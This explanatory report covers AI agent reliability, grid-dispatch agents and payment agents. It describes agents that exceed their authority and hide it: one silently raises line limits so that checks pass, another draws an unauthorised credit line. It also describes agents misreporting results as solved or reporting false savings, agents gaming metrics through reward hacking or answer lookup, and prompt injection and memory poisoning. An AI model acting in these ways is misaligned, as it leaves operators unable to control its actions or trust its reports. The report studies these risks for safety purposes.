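Researchers cannot yet say how often an agent in real use would cause a disaster, but they can measure simpler properties, such as whether it gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties in 15 models and found that, over two years, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

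### How the Princeton study worked

The group tested models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The OpenAI models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (in two settings) and GPT-5.5. The Google models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. The Anthropic models were Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

Every model attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps to reach a single checkable answer. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database, and can issue refunds or cancel tickets. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the group used the remaining 26.

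Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers wherever they could. Most of the remaining variation came from the computing itself, such as rounding errors that depend on how busy a server is.

They then varied the conditions by rewording each instruction in five ways, making tools fail 20% of the time, and changing the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a separate language model checked the record for broken rules. The researchers used all these results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

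| Group | What the metrics cover | Example of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the outcome, the kinds of action, their order and the cost stay the same across repeats | The agent approves a refund in three runs and refuses it in two |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, format changes and rewording | The agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
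| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 55% of the time |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The agent opens an account without checking the caller's identity |

### Scoring consistency and safety

The researchers score the consistency of outcomes by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and averaging the results over all tasks. For a single task, five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome was the same every time.

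Two agents could each handle the same ten refund requests five times and succeed in 80% of their runs, but differ in consistency. If the first always gets the same eight requests right and the same two wrong, it scores 1 for consistency. If the second gets each request right four times out of five, it scores 0.36. Staff could quickly find the two requests the first agent gets wrong and handle such requests themselves, but they couldn't predict which request the second agent would get wrong next.

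An earlier draft, which the group announced in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, covered 14 models and contained an error in this formula. The error gave a score of zero to any task on which the agent's results were not all the same. The group also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers, in some cases by going straight to a website that hosts them, and blocked the routes it found. The final version is therefore the one to use for comparing figures.

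The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety has its own score, which is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of its runs scores 0.99 for safety. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, these violations would lower it by 0.0025, and a slight improvement in handling reworded requests could offset that drop. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

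### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The group publishes its results on a dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over both sets of tasks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest models, to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the newest. Their reliability scores are 0.69 and 0.85.

The accuracy and reliability scales are hard to compare, because even a poor agent scores well above zero for reliability. Distance from a perfect score is a fairer comparison. From the older model to the newer one, that distance shrank by about three quarters for accuracy and about half for reliability.

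Reliability has lagged behind accuracy most clearly on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with accuracy up from 52.5% to 76.2%, but Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows reliability rising only from 0.78 to 0.82. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Agents appear more reliable in customer service. The table compares three models on the airline tasks, using Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

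| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Share of runs without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate fell by almost half and the gap to perfect reliability shrank by about two fifths, so reliability on these tasks improved nearly as much as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service is more structured than GAIA's open-ended questions and leaves fewer ways to go wrong. If so, a bank's agent might be more reliable at processing refunds than at investigating unusual transactions.

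### Calibration improved and consistency lagged

Most of GPT-5.5's gain came from better calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where its stated confidence is 80%.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which tasks to check. A separate metric, discrimination, is the chance that an agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent on average, scored 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on the airline tasks. A bank that let this agent handle the cases it was sure about and sent the rest to staff would catch few of its mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the airline tasks, at 0.72.

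Consistency changed less. GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.83 on the airline tasks means that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at five to seven of the 26 tasks. On GAIA, Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency score of 0.61. Its score for consistency of outcomes alone was 0.60, which means that its results were mixed on at least four questions in ten.

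Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. The order hardly matters for a research assistant, but a bank needs its agent to screen a payment before releasing it, and an auditor's approval of one sequence of steps does not cover the others.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' wider choice of ways to solve a problem, but the formula for consistency may also explain part of it. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solved only 12.9% of the questions but scored 0.84 for consistency of outcomes, far above GPT-5.5. It was consistent largely because it kept failing. As an agent improves, it starts to sometimes solve questions that it always failed before, so its consistency score can fall for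 a while even though nothing has got worse. The metric is therefore less independent of accuracy than the researchers intended, and part of the lag on GAIA may be temporary.

In the robustness tests, most agents handled tool failures well, but many had trouble with rewording. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99% of its accuracy when tools failed and 86% when the researchers rephrased the questions.

### Violations became rarer but remained serious

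The airline agents had to follow four kinds of rule: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify customers' identities, and resist attempts to talk them out of the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%, the largest improvement in the study. GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly milder, with an average severity of 0.6 compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. GPT-5.5's average is rough because it comes from a handful of runs. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer violations than GPT-5.5, but the difference is too small to mean much. A language model identified the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

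### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Published results for agents often count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. An operator usually needs the agent to succeed in all k. If an agent succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the two measures are:

- at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success every time: p^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 43% chance of succeeding every time. If the chance per attempt is 50%, those figures fall to 99.6% and 0.4%. Counting an agent as successful if it succeeds at least once can therefore make one that fails half the time look almost perfect.

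These figures change if the attempts are not independent. An agent that solves the same 90% of its tasks on every attempt and always fails the rest scores 90% on both measures. The gap between the measures shows how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success in all k attempts alongside average accuracy.

Counting an agent as successful if it succeeds at least once in several attempts is appropriate when someone can recognise the successful attempt before acting on it. For example, an agent might draft eight dispatch plans while a simulator discards those that overload a line. Without such a check, extra attempts help less. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, cites tests of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved the results.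 One reason was that the agents often could not identify which of their attempts had worked. A payment agent gets only one attempt, because that attempt moves the money.

### Longer tasks

The tasks in the Princeton study are short compared with a day's work in a treasury or a control room. Albayaydh and colleagues found that failures increase more than proportionally as tasks get longer. In one set of tests from 2025, web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of earlier work. The agents still had access to the information they needed, but they had mostly lost track of the goal and were repeating steps that led nowhere.

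Figures like these go out of date quickly. Albayaydh and colleagues also cite measurements by METR, a research organisation that times human experts on the tasks it gives to AI models. In early 2025, models almost always completed tasks that took an expert less than four minutes, but rarely completed those that took more than four hours. The length of task that models could complete in half of their attempts had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would be about eight times as long by the end of 2026.

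Operators need a success rate far above 50%. If an agent finishes eight-hour tasks half the time and fatal errors occur at a constant rate, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of about 40 seconds. Real agents don't follow this rule exactly, and short tasks may be easier for other reasons. Still, the calculation shows why a bank would be right to watch an agent closely during a ten-minute job, even if the agent can often complete much longer ones.

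Some older results in the review suggest that outside programs that check an agent's plans might improve reliability. When researchers asked GPT-4 to plan multi-day trips under many constraints, only 0.6% of its plans met all of them, though it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and combining such models with programs that checked the plans raised the figure to about 65%. Newer models would do better unaided, but the large gain from adding these programs is encouraging for power grids, where operators already have programs that check plans against physical limits.

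A checking program helps less when the agent starts from invented information. In tests with incomplete instructions, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. An invented account number can have a valid format and pass a simple check.

### Teams of agents

Suppliers often divide a long job among several agents, with one planning, others doing the work and another reviewing it. This can help when the parts are separate, but it also introduces new sources of error. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a classification of agent-team failures into three main types: unclear specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

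In some of the experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, teams in which one agent directed others exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer. This happened even when longer chains completed more of the tasks, so a company that tracked only completed tasks would see an improvement.

Pan and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents passing work along without new information from outside can do no better than a single ideal decision maker with the same information. The chain may do worse, because each handover can lose or distort something. Real models aren't ideal decision makers, so a second agent may still notice the first one's mistake. But the result suggests giving a reviewing agent information the first one lacked, such as a fresh reading from the grid or the original invoice. A reviewer that sees only the first agent's summary cannot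 discover what the summary left out.

A mistake can also arise when every part of a system seems to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model then presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Testing the retrieval program and the language model separately might not reveal the problem, so a test has to cover the whole system, including the technician.

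### Will more capable models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that, until an agent is perfect, it matters whether it fails on a known set of tasks or on different ones each time. They accept that an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, but they consider this irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

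The point about harder tests is the weakest part of this reply, because a job such as handling airline refunds does not get harder when researchers write a harder benchmark. If the job stays the same, successively better models could come close to doing it perfectly, and the airline results are consistent with that. The GAIA results are evidence against it, at least for the models tested so far. Institutions may also give better agents harder work, and the agents' results would then vary again.

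The study cannot show how reliable the newest models are. The group had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published its final results, and the dashboard has no later models either.

Even if greater capability fixed the inconsistency that the study measures, rare failures could remain. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would succeed in all five runs on 99.5% of its tasks. Its consistency score would be barely different from that of an agent that fails once in 10 million attempts.

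### What these tests leave out

The airline test is also small. Its 26 tasks give 130 runs if the agent attempts each one five times. Even if none of those runs had a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as one in 43 by the rule of three. Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than separate tasks would.

The researchers also used only one arrangement of tools and instructions for each set of tasks, so a bank that builds its own agent around the same model could get different results. They did not include attackers in the tests, though a payment agent would meet them in use.

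Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed the use of agents in power systems and three other engineering fields. They argue that general tests miss the failures specific to each field. GAIA, for example, checks an answer against a known solution but does not test whether a dispatch plan respects the N-1 rule. Errors on a grid or in a market can also spread, whereas a wrong refund does not affect the airline's other customers.

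The faults in the Princeton study occurred at a fixed rate, but in a storm a grid operator may lose several sensors and a communication link at once, just when it needs them most. An agent that copes with one failed tool by consulting another may then have no working tool left. The severity scale is also limited. It stops at 1, so a refund of a few hundred euros to the wrong person and a payment error that bankrupts the bank could both receive the top score.

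## What can go wrong when an agent helps run a power grid?

An agent can write a clear dispatch plan that would overload a power line. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) points out that a person skimming the agent's explanation, or a language model judging it, will not notice such an error. Finding it requires recalculating what the plan would do to the grid.

An agent might revise a region's dispatch every fifteen minutes. In each cycle it would read the state of the grid, formulate a problem for the optimiser, change the problem if it has no solution, and carry out the switching operations in order. It would also keep a record of what worked, and it might ask other agents for spare capacity.

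Zhang and colleagues list eight ways this cycle could fail. They present these as predictions that experience could refute, because the few existing prototypes act only on simulators. They leave out any failure that would also affect a system trained by trial and error, then frozen and fitted with a filter on its actions. The list therefore covers only the risks that agents add to those of older automation.

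### Reading the grid and choosing a simulator

To find out why a problem has no solution, an agent needs more than power readings. It may look for outage schedules, weather reports and equipment settings, and some of the most useful data are inside the isolated networks of operational technology. Zhang and colleagues predict that agents will tend to break this isolation, and that the ones that break it most will also be the most useful. A conventional program reads a fixed list of inputs, so it has no opportunity to do this.

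Free text may mislead an agent. Suppose a maintenance note gives a line's capacity as 900 megawatts when the correct figure is 600. An optimiser doesn't use the note, but an agent may read it and use the wrong number. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting text that the model treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection.

An agent can find the right information and still use it badly. In tests on synthetic industrial data, *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to compare several. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

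Another of the eight predictions is that the agent may choose the wrong simulator. Engineers have several, and the faster ones leave out some of the physics. A common shortcut, the DC approximation, calculates how power flows through the lines but ignores voltage. A person normally decides when it is good enough, but an agent would decide for itself during each cycle.

Agents can also misreport what a solver did. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) ranks reporting a result as optimal when the solver stopped without finding an answer as the most damaging error of this type. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gives a milder example in a log of its agent solving a test grid with 118 buses (the points where lines, power plants and customers connect). In the log, customers used 4,242 megawatts, but the power plants produced only 3,868. The agent pointed out the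 gap and suggested possible causes, yet still reported the case as solved with no violations. On a real grid, a shortfall of that size would pull the frequency down within seconds.

### Changing the problem without permission

Suppose a city needs 1,040 megawatts. Its own power plant can produce 500, and the lines from outside can carry another 500, so the solver finds no solution. One option is to overload the lines briefly. Lines heat up slowly, so this may be safe, but utilities have rules about who may allow it and for how long.

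An agent might raise the limit on the lines from 500 to 550 megawatts and run the solver again. The solver now finds an optimal plan. If the program that checks the plan takes its limits from the same file, it finds no violation, and the cycle looks ordinary in the records. Zhang and colleagues describe this as using an authority that nobody granted. Older control systems can break a limit too, but they leave it where engineers set it, so a check reveals the violation. When an agent changes the problem, the check compares the plan with the changed version.

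*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes AgentiGrid, a research agent that can change line ratings and voltage limits in a simulated grid. The program then checks for violations against the changed limits. This is reasonable in a planning study, where an engineer may want to know what a stronger line would achieve. If an agent raised a line's rating in a control room, the same check would hide the change and could miss a real overload.

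Two of the four models that Konjicija and Peleš tested solved a different problem from the one they were given. The task was to cut costs by adjusting the output of the power plants, but the dispatch was already the cheapest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly found nothing to save. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed which plants were running and reported savings of 37% and 35%, which was possible because the test grid had a lot of spare capacity running. A dispatcher who looked only at the cost would have seen a large saving, but the grid had lost part of its protection against a sudden failure. Konjicija and Peleš expect that defining the two tasks more clearly, adjusting output and choosing which plants run, would fix this. They do not report that any model raised a limit to escape an impossible problem.

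Relaxing a limit is sometimes justified. Many conventional dispatch programs will exceed a limit at a high penalty price if there is no other solution. An agent that never relaxed a limit could leave the dispatcher without a plan while demand was still rising. But engineers set the penalty prices in advance, and the program reports each limit it exceeds. The danger is that an agent may choose for itself which limit to exceed and leave no record of it.

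### Unsafe steps between two safe states

A good plan can be dangerous if the agent carries out its steps in the wrong order. Suppose three identical lines share a flow of 120 megawatts, and each can carry 70. The operator wants to replace one of them with a fourth, identical line. The table compares the two orders.

| Order | Stage | Flow on each line | Flow on each line if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
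| Either | Start: three lines | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| Open the old line first | Two lines | 60 MW | 120 MW, an overload |
| Close the new line first | Four lines | 30 MW | 40 MW |
| Either | End: three lines | 40 MW | 60 MW |

If the operator opens the old line first, the two remaining lines carry 60 megawatts each, which is within their limits, but the grid no longer satisfies the N-1 rule. If one of the two lines fails, the other carries 120 megawatts, its relay disconnects it, and everyone who depends on these lines loses power. Closing the new line first keeps the grid secure throughout. If that is impossible, for example because the new line needs the old one's circuit breaker, the operator can first reduce the flow to 70 megawatts by producing more power on the other side.

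The wrong order would almost always work. If each of the two remaining lines fails once a year on average, and the grid spends 20 minutes in the middle stage, the chance that a line fails during that stage is 2 × 20/525,600, or about one in 13,000. In a storm that makes failures a hundred times as frequent, it is about one in 130. An agent that learned only from results would probably record the wrong order as a success.

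Checking the final state does not help, because both orders end in the same state. The agents in *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) undo a simulated plan if it leaves the grid no better than before. This is a useful safeguard against plans that don't work, but it would accept both orders in the table. It looks for overloads, voltages outside their limits and disconnected buses, so it could also accept a plan that breaks the N-1 rule.

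An ordinary program could check every intermediate state if the agent wrote its plan in a fixed format. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that writes its plans this way. The model proposes which extra lines to open after a utility shuts off part of its network for public safety, and a program can verify the list before anyone acts on it.

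### Promising the same reserve twice

Grid operators keep power plants and batteries in reserve to replace a plant that suddenly fails. Suppose an operator's agent needs 100 megawatts of reserve and asks two companies for 50 each. Each company's own agent then obtains the 50 megawatts from the same 50-megawatt battery. Each promise looks sound on its own, but the operator's records show 100 megawatts of reserve when the battery can supply only 50.

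Nobody notices the error until a large plant fails and the operator calls on the full reserve. If that happens only once a year, the error may go unnoticed for months. When it does happen, half the reserve doesn't arrive, the frequency falls further than planned, and automatic relays may have to disconnect customers to stop the fall.

People, too, can sell the same capacity twice, which is one reason operators keep registers of reserves. Zhang and colleagues expect agents to make double selling harder to deal with, because agents choose during operation which other agents to ask, and those may ask others. A register that lists only the companies at the top of the chain would not show that two promises depend on the same battery. This prediction has less support than the one about changing the problem, because none of the grid experiments described below had agents negotiate over reserves.

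### Autonomy earned on quiet days

An agent that remembers earlier sessions can develop habits that nobody approved. If it once let the voltage run slightly high and nothing went wrong, it may keep doing so until the exception becomes its normal practice. Zhang and colleagues expect such a habit to raise no alarm, because no single decision looks unusual.

Their last prediction is that agents will earn autonomy in normal conditions but need it in rare ones. An agent that revises the dispatch every fifteen minutes completes about 70,000 cycles in two years. If stress conditions occur in one hour out of 10,000, only about seven of those cycles fall under stress. Even if the seven were independent and the agent handled them all well, it could still fail in one stress cycle out of three. The evidence is weaker still because all seven might come from a single storm.

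Part of that two-year record would also come from earlier versions of the agent, which had different memories and tools. Zhang and colleagues therefore want agents to be promoted on evidence from rare conditions rather than on running hours, and they propose a scale of autonomy levels backed by drills.

Human dispatchers also spend most of their careers in normal conditions and prepare for rare ones in training simulators. Agents could train this way too if the simulated emergencies included the missing data and confusing messages that come with real ones.

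### What experiments with grid agents have found

Agents do best on the easiest tests. All six models that Jin and colleagues tested solved the dispatch problem on the 118-bus grid. But in the published log, the busiest line used only 3.97% of its capacity, so few plans would have overloaded anything. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) note that the standard test grids in the archive that GridMind used have practically unlimited transmission and generation. Success on these grids shows that an agent can operate the software, but it is little evidence of how the agent would manage a congested grid.

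Jin and colleagues also asked the models which single outages would be most dangerous. Five models named the same five lines and reported a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini named four of those lines and a different fifth, and reported 165%. There was no reference answer, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five missed a worse outage.

Tsybina and colleagues built test grids with tighter limits and wrote tasks at six levels of difficulty. Their agent, an early version of AgentiGrid, solved many tasks at the two easiest levels, such as finding every bus that could supply a new 100-megawatt customer. It produced no results from the third level up, where the tasks began to require testing outages. With GPT-5.4, it spent its effort working out what counted as an outage and never sent one to the solver. This failure is fairly harmless because a dispatcher can see that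 there is no answer.

In the same study, the agent left out part of the new customer's demand in half of its attempts at the easiest task when it used DeepSeek's model. It noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, but the surrounding software wrongly treated the corrected calculation as a repeat and returned the old results. Even when the calculations were right, the agent's additional recommendations did not match the solver's numbers.

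By September 2026, AgentiGrid could complete outage studies on a 200-bus grid. Konjicija and Peleš asked four models to find the most critical single outages. All four correctly identified the most expensive one, the loss of a line from a nuclear power plant, which raised costs by 21.6%. Two other outages were far more serious because they left no feasible way to run the grid, which could lead to a blackout. Three models found only one of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither. The researchers suggest that the models put cost first because the instructions mentioned it first. The grid has only 246 lines and transformers, so an ordinary program could have tested the loss of each one.

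Dangerous failures are harder to find when they involve two components at once. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) gave agents a 39-bus grid with 1,035 possible pairs of line outages and let them check 80 pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple rule that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%, and random choice found 8%. The agents could also have adjusted the power plants to reduce the damage, but none of the language models tried.

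Agents did better when the instructions set out each step. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a list of ten short circuits and told them to estimate the effects, simulate the three worst and test some remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs. The weaker models failed mostly because they had trouble operating the simulator. But for one short circuit, all five models that could complete the task underestimated the voltage drop.

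The table brings together the test conditions and main results.

| Study | Test grid and cases | Result | Stress conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Dispatch and single outages on 118 buses | 100% success on dispatch; one of six models ranked outages differently | No; lines almost empty |
| Zhang, Saber and colleagues | Seven scenarios on three grids of up to 69 buses | 100% for four models, 63% and 44% for two smaller ones | Partly; up to 29 simultaneous violations |
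| Tsybina and colleagues | Two easiest levels on 100 and 1,000 buses, ten attempts each | 40 of 40 with GPT-5.4, 30 of 40 with DeepSeek | No; outage tasks gave no results |
| Konjicija and Peleš | Three tasks on 200 buses, one run per model | All models missed at least one infeasible outage | Partly; single outages and varying wind |
| Mylonas and colleagues | 1,035 double outages on 39 buses, in eight variants | Best model found 30% of the worst 20 | Partly; double outages, but no voltage |
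| Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues | Ten short circuits, ten runs per model | From 0% to 100%, depending on the model | Partly; severe faults, one at a time |

None of these experiments combined several outages with faulty measurements or broken tools, as a real storm might. The scenarios from Zhang, Saber and colleagues come closest, since they include faults that cut off up to 13 buses. But their agents could place batteries wherever they were needed, which a dispatcher can rarely do during an emergency.

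The tests also included few runs. An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a failure rate of 26%. Newer models may search more thoroughly, but it would take far more runs to show that they rarely miss a dangerous outage.

Several models can also make the same mistake. Trashchenkov tested three agents on 41 small engineering tasks. The two best produced acceptable answers to 40 of them, but all three failed the same storage-scheduling task in the same way. In another case, the marking program rejected an answer that all three agents gave, but the answer was right. Agreement between agents is a good reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that they are correct.

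### How local faults become blackouts

Two large blackouts show what a missed warning or a poorly chosen remedy can lead to. No AI agent played a part in either.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. According to the two governments' joint task force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. The operators didn't know this, and for more than an hour they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Meanwhile, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A software tool at the regional coordinator that might have revealed the danger was also not working for much of that time.

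Shortly after 4 p.m., a relay disconnected another major line because of the heavy flow and low voltage. The failures then spread across the northeast within minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that point could have prevented the wider blackout, but someone would have had to cut off many customers deliberately, with incomplete information. An agent that relied on the same alarm software would have missed the same problems as the operators, and its regular reports that all was well might have reassured them further.

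In the half hour before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the grid's voltage and frequency swung back and forth. Operators changed how power flowed through the network and across the border to calm the swings. The expert panel set up by Europe's grid operators found that these measures worked but also raised the voltage. Power plants then began to disconnect, and each loss pushed the voltage higher, which caused more plants to disconnect. The grid collapsed in roughly half a minute.

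An agent that judged its success by whether the swings had stopped would have concluded that those measures worked. One that tested them with the DC approximation would have found no danger, because that method leaves out voltage. Once the plants began to disconnect, neither a dispatcher nor a language model could have worked out a response in time, so any useful decision had to come earlier, when the grid still seemed to be under control.

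### The case for using agents

The strongest reason to use agents is that dispatchers' work is growing. Operators have to revise their plans more often because wind and solar output changes quickly, and coordinate many more small producers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this workload grows with the size of the system, while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow as fast. They give no staffing figures, but CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, also lists data overload and rising mental strain among the control-room problems that AI might ease.

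New customers add to the pressure. Tsybina and colleagues cite an industry estimate that data centres added 43.8 gigawatts of demand to American utilities in five years, and that developers plan another 114.2 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030. Engineers must study where the grid can accommodate these data centres. Much of this work is repetitive, and an agent that prepares the studies would leave engineers more time for difficult cases.

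Speed is another advantage. In the short-circuit tests, the successful models typically took six to twelve minutes to rank the faults, run the simulations and compare remedies. An agent could also watch for contradictions between sources. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators received outside phone calls about trouble on their lines while their screens showed nothing unusual. An agent with separate access to both kinds of information might have recognised earlier that the alarms had failed.

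These arguments support giving dispatchers more help, but not necessarily giving agents the authority to act. For a well-defined search, such as testing the outage of each component in turn, a conventional program is cheaper to run and more reliable than the agents tested so far. Agents are more useful when information is scattered across reports, messages and measurements, or when somebody has to decide which calculation to run. If a dispatcher still makes the decision, a mistaken warning from an agent wastes a few minutes, but an agent's failure to warn can do much more harm if the dispatcher has stopped looking for trouble independently.

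## What can go wrong when agents act in payments and markets?

A bank whose agent sends money to the wrong accounts may lose a large sum while other banks carry on as usual. If ten banks' agents all hold back payments on the same afternoon, customers across the payment system go unpaid, even though each bank's decision may have been defensible. A cap on payment size helps against the wrong transfer but not against the simultaneous delays, because holding back a payment doesn't exceed a cap.

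### Errors inside one firm

The Financial Stability Board lists several risks that agents create or make worse, including unauthorised actions, erroneous actions and disruption to connected systems.

An agent takes an unauthorised action when it does something the firm has not permitted. The Financial Stability Board says this can happen because agents can change their own objectives in response to what they encounter. Suppose a bank tells its treasury agent to send all the day's large payments by 5 p.m., but at 4 p.m. the account is €200 million short. Only the treasurer may draw on the bank's emergency credit line, but the agent has access to the line because it checks the balance every morning. The agent draws the money and the payments leave on time. The day's report shows no problem, but the lenders behind the credit line may now wonder whether the bank is in trouble.

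DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the Board's final report in which a large life insurer found in tests that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

An erroneous action is a wrong action that the agent has permission to take. A portfolio manager might write "sell 50,000 of the fund" and mean €50,000. If the agent sells 50,000 units at €80 each, it has sold €4 million. Both orders are a normal size for the firm, so no limit blocks the larger one. An agent can also score well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to encourage, which researchers call reward hacking. If a bank judges an agent by how many payments fail, the agent could cancel doubtful payments just before the deadline so that they don't count as failures. The Financial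 Stability Board warns that some errors may appear only once the agent is in live use.

A trivial fault can disrupt connected systems. For example, a bank's payment interface might be able to answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 600 from the bank's agents. A brief fault delays the replies, and every agent that has waited two seconds sends its request again. The load doubles to 1,200, which slows the replies further and makes the agents resend even more. The fault may last only a few seconds, but the overload continues until someone stops the agents. Ordinary programs can cause the same problem, and engineers prevent it by making them wait longer after each attempt. Instead of waiting, an agent might try another route, such as a second payment channel whose check for duplicates doesn't cover the first, and the customer would then pay twice.

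Attackers can also plant false information in the material an agent consults, which the Financial Stability Board calls memory poisoning. An attacker might send an email claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent stores the new number and uses it three weeks later, when nobody remembers the email.

When a firm divides work among several agents, another risk is that shared blind spots lead them to make the same mistake. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They also describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them independently. Suppose one agent prepares a payment, another screens it for fraud and a third checks it against sanctions lists. If all three accept the same forged invoice, a manager sees three approvals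 and has less reason to check the invoice than if only one agent had approved it.

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) want organisations to study such cascades before approving a system, including cases where one agent's failure triggers failures in the agents that depend on it. Neither work estimates how often cascades happen in banks, so for now the argument rests on plausible mechanisms.

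### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, a fault in ordinary trading software cost Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. No AI agent was involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the sequence of events. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

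The fault was in a program called SMARS, which took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. As the small orders went through, a counter added up the shares and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that, if Power Peg was activated, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

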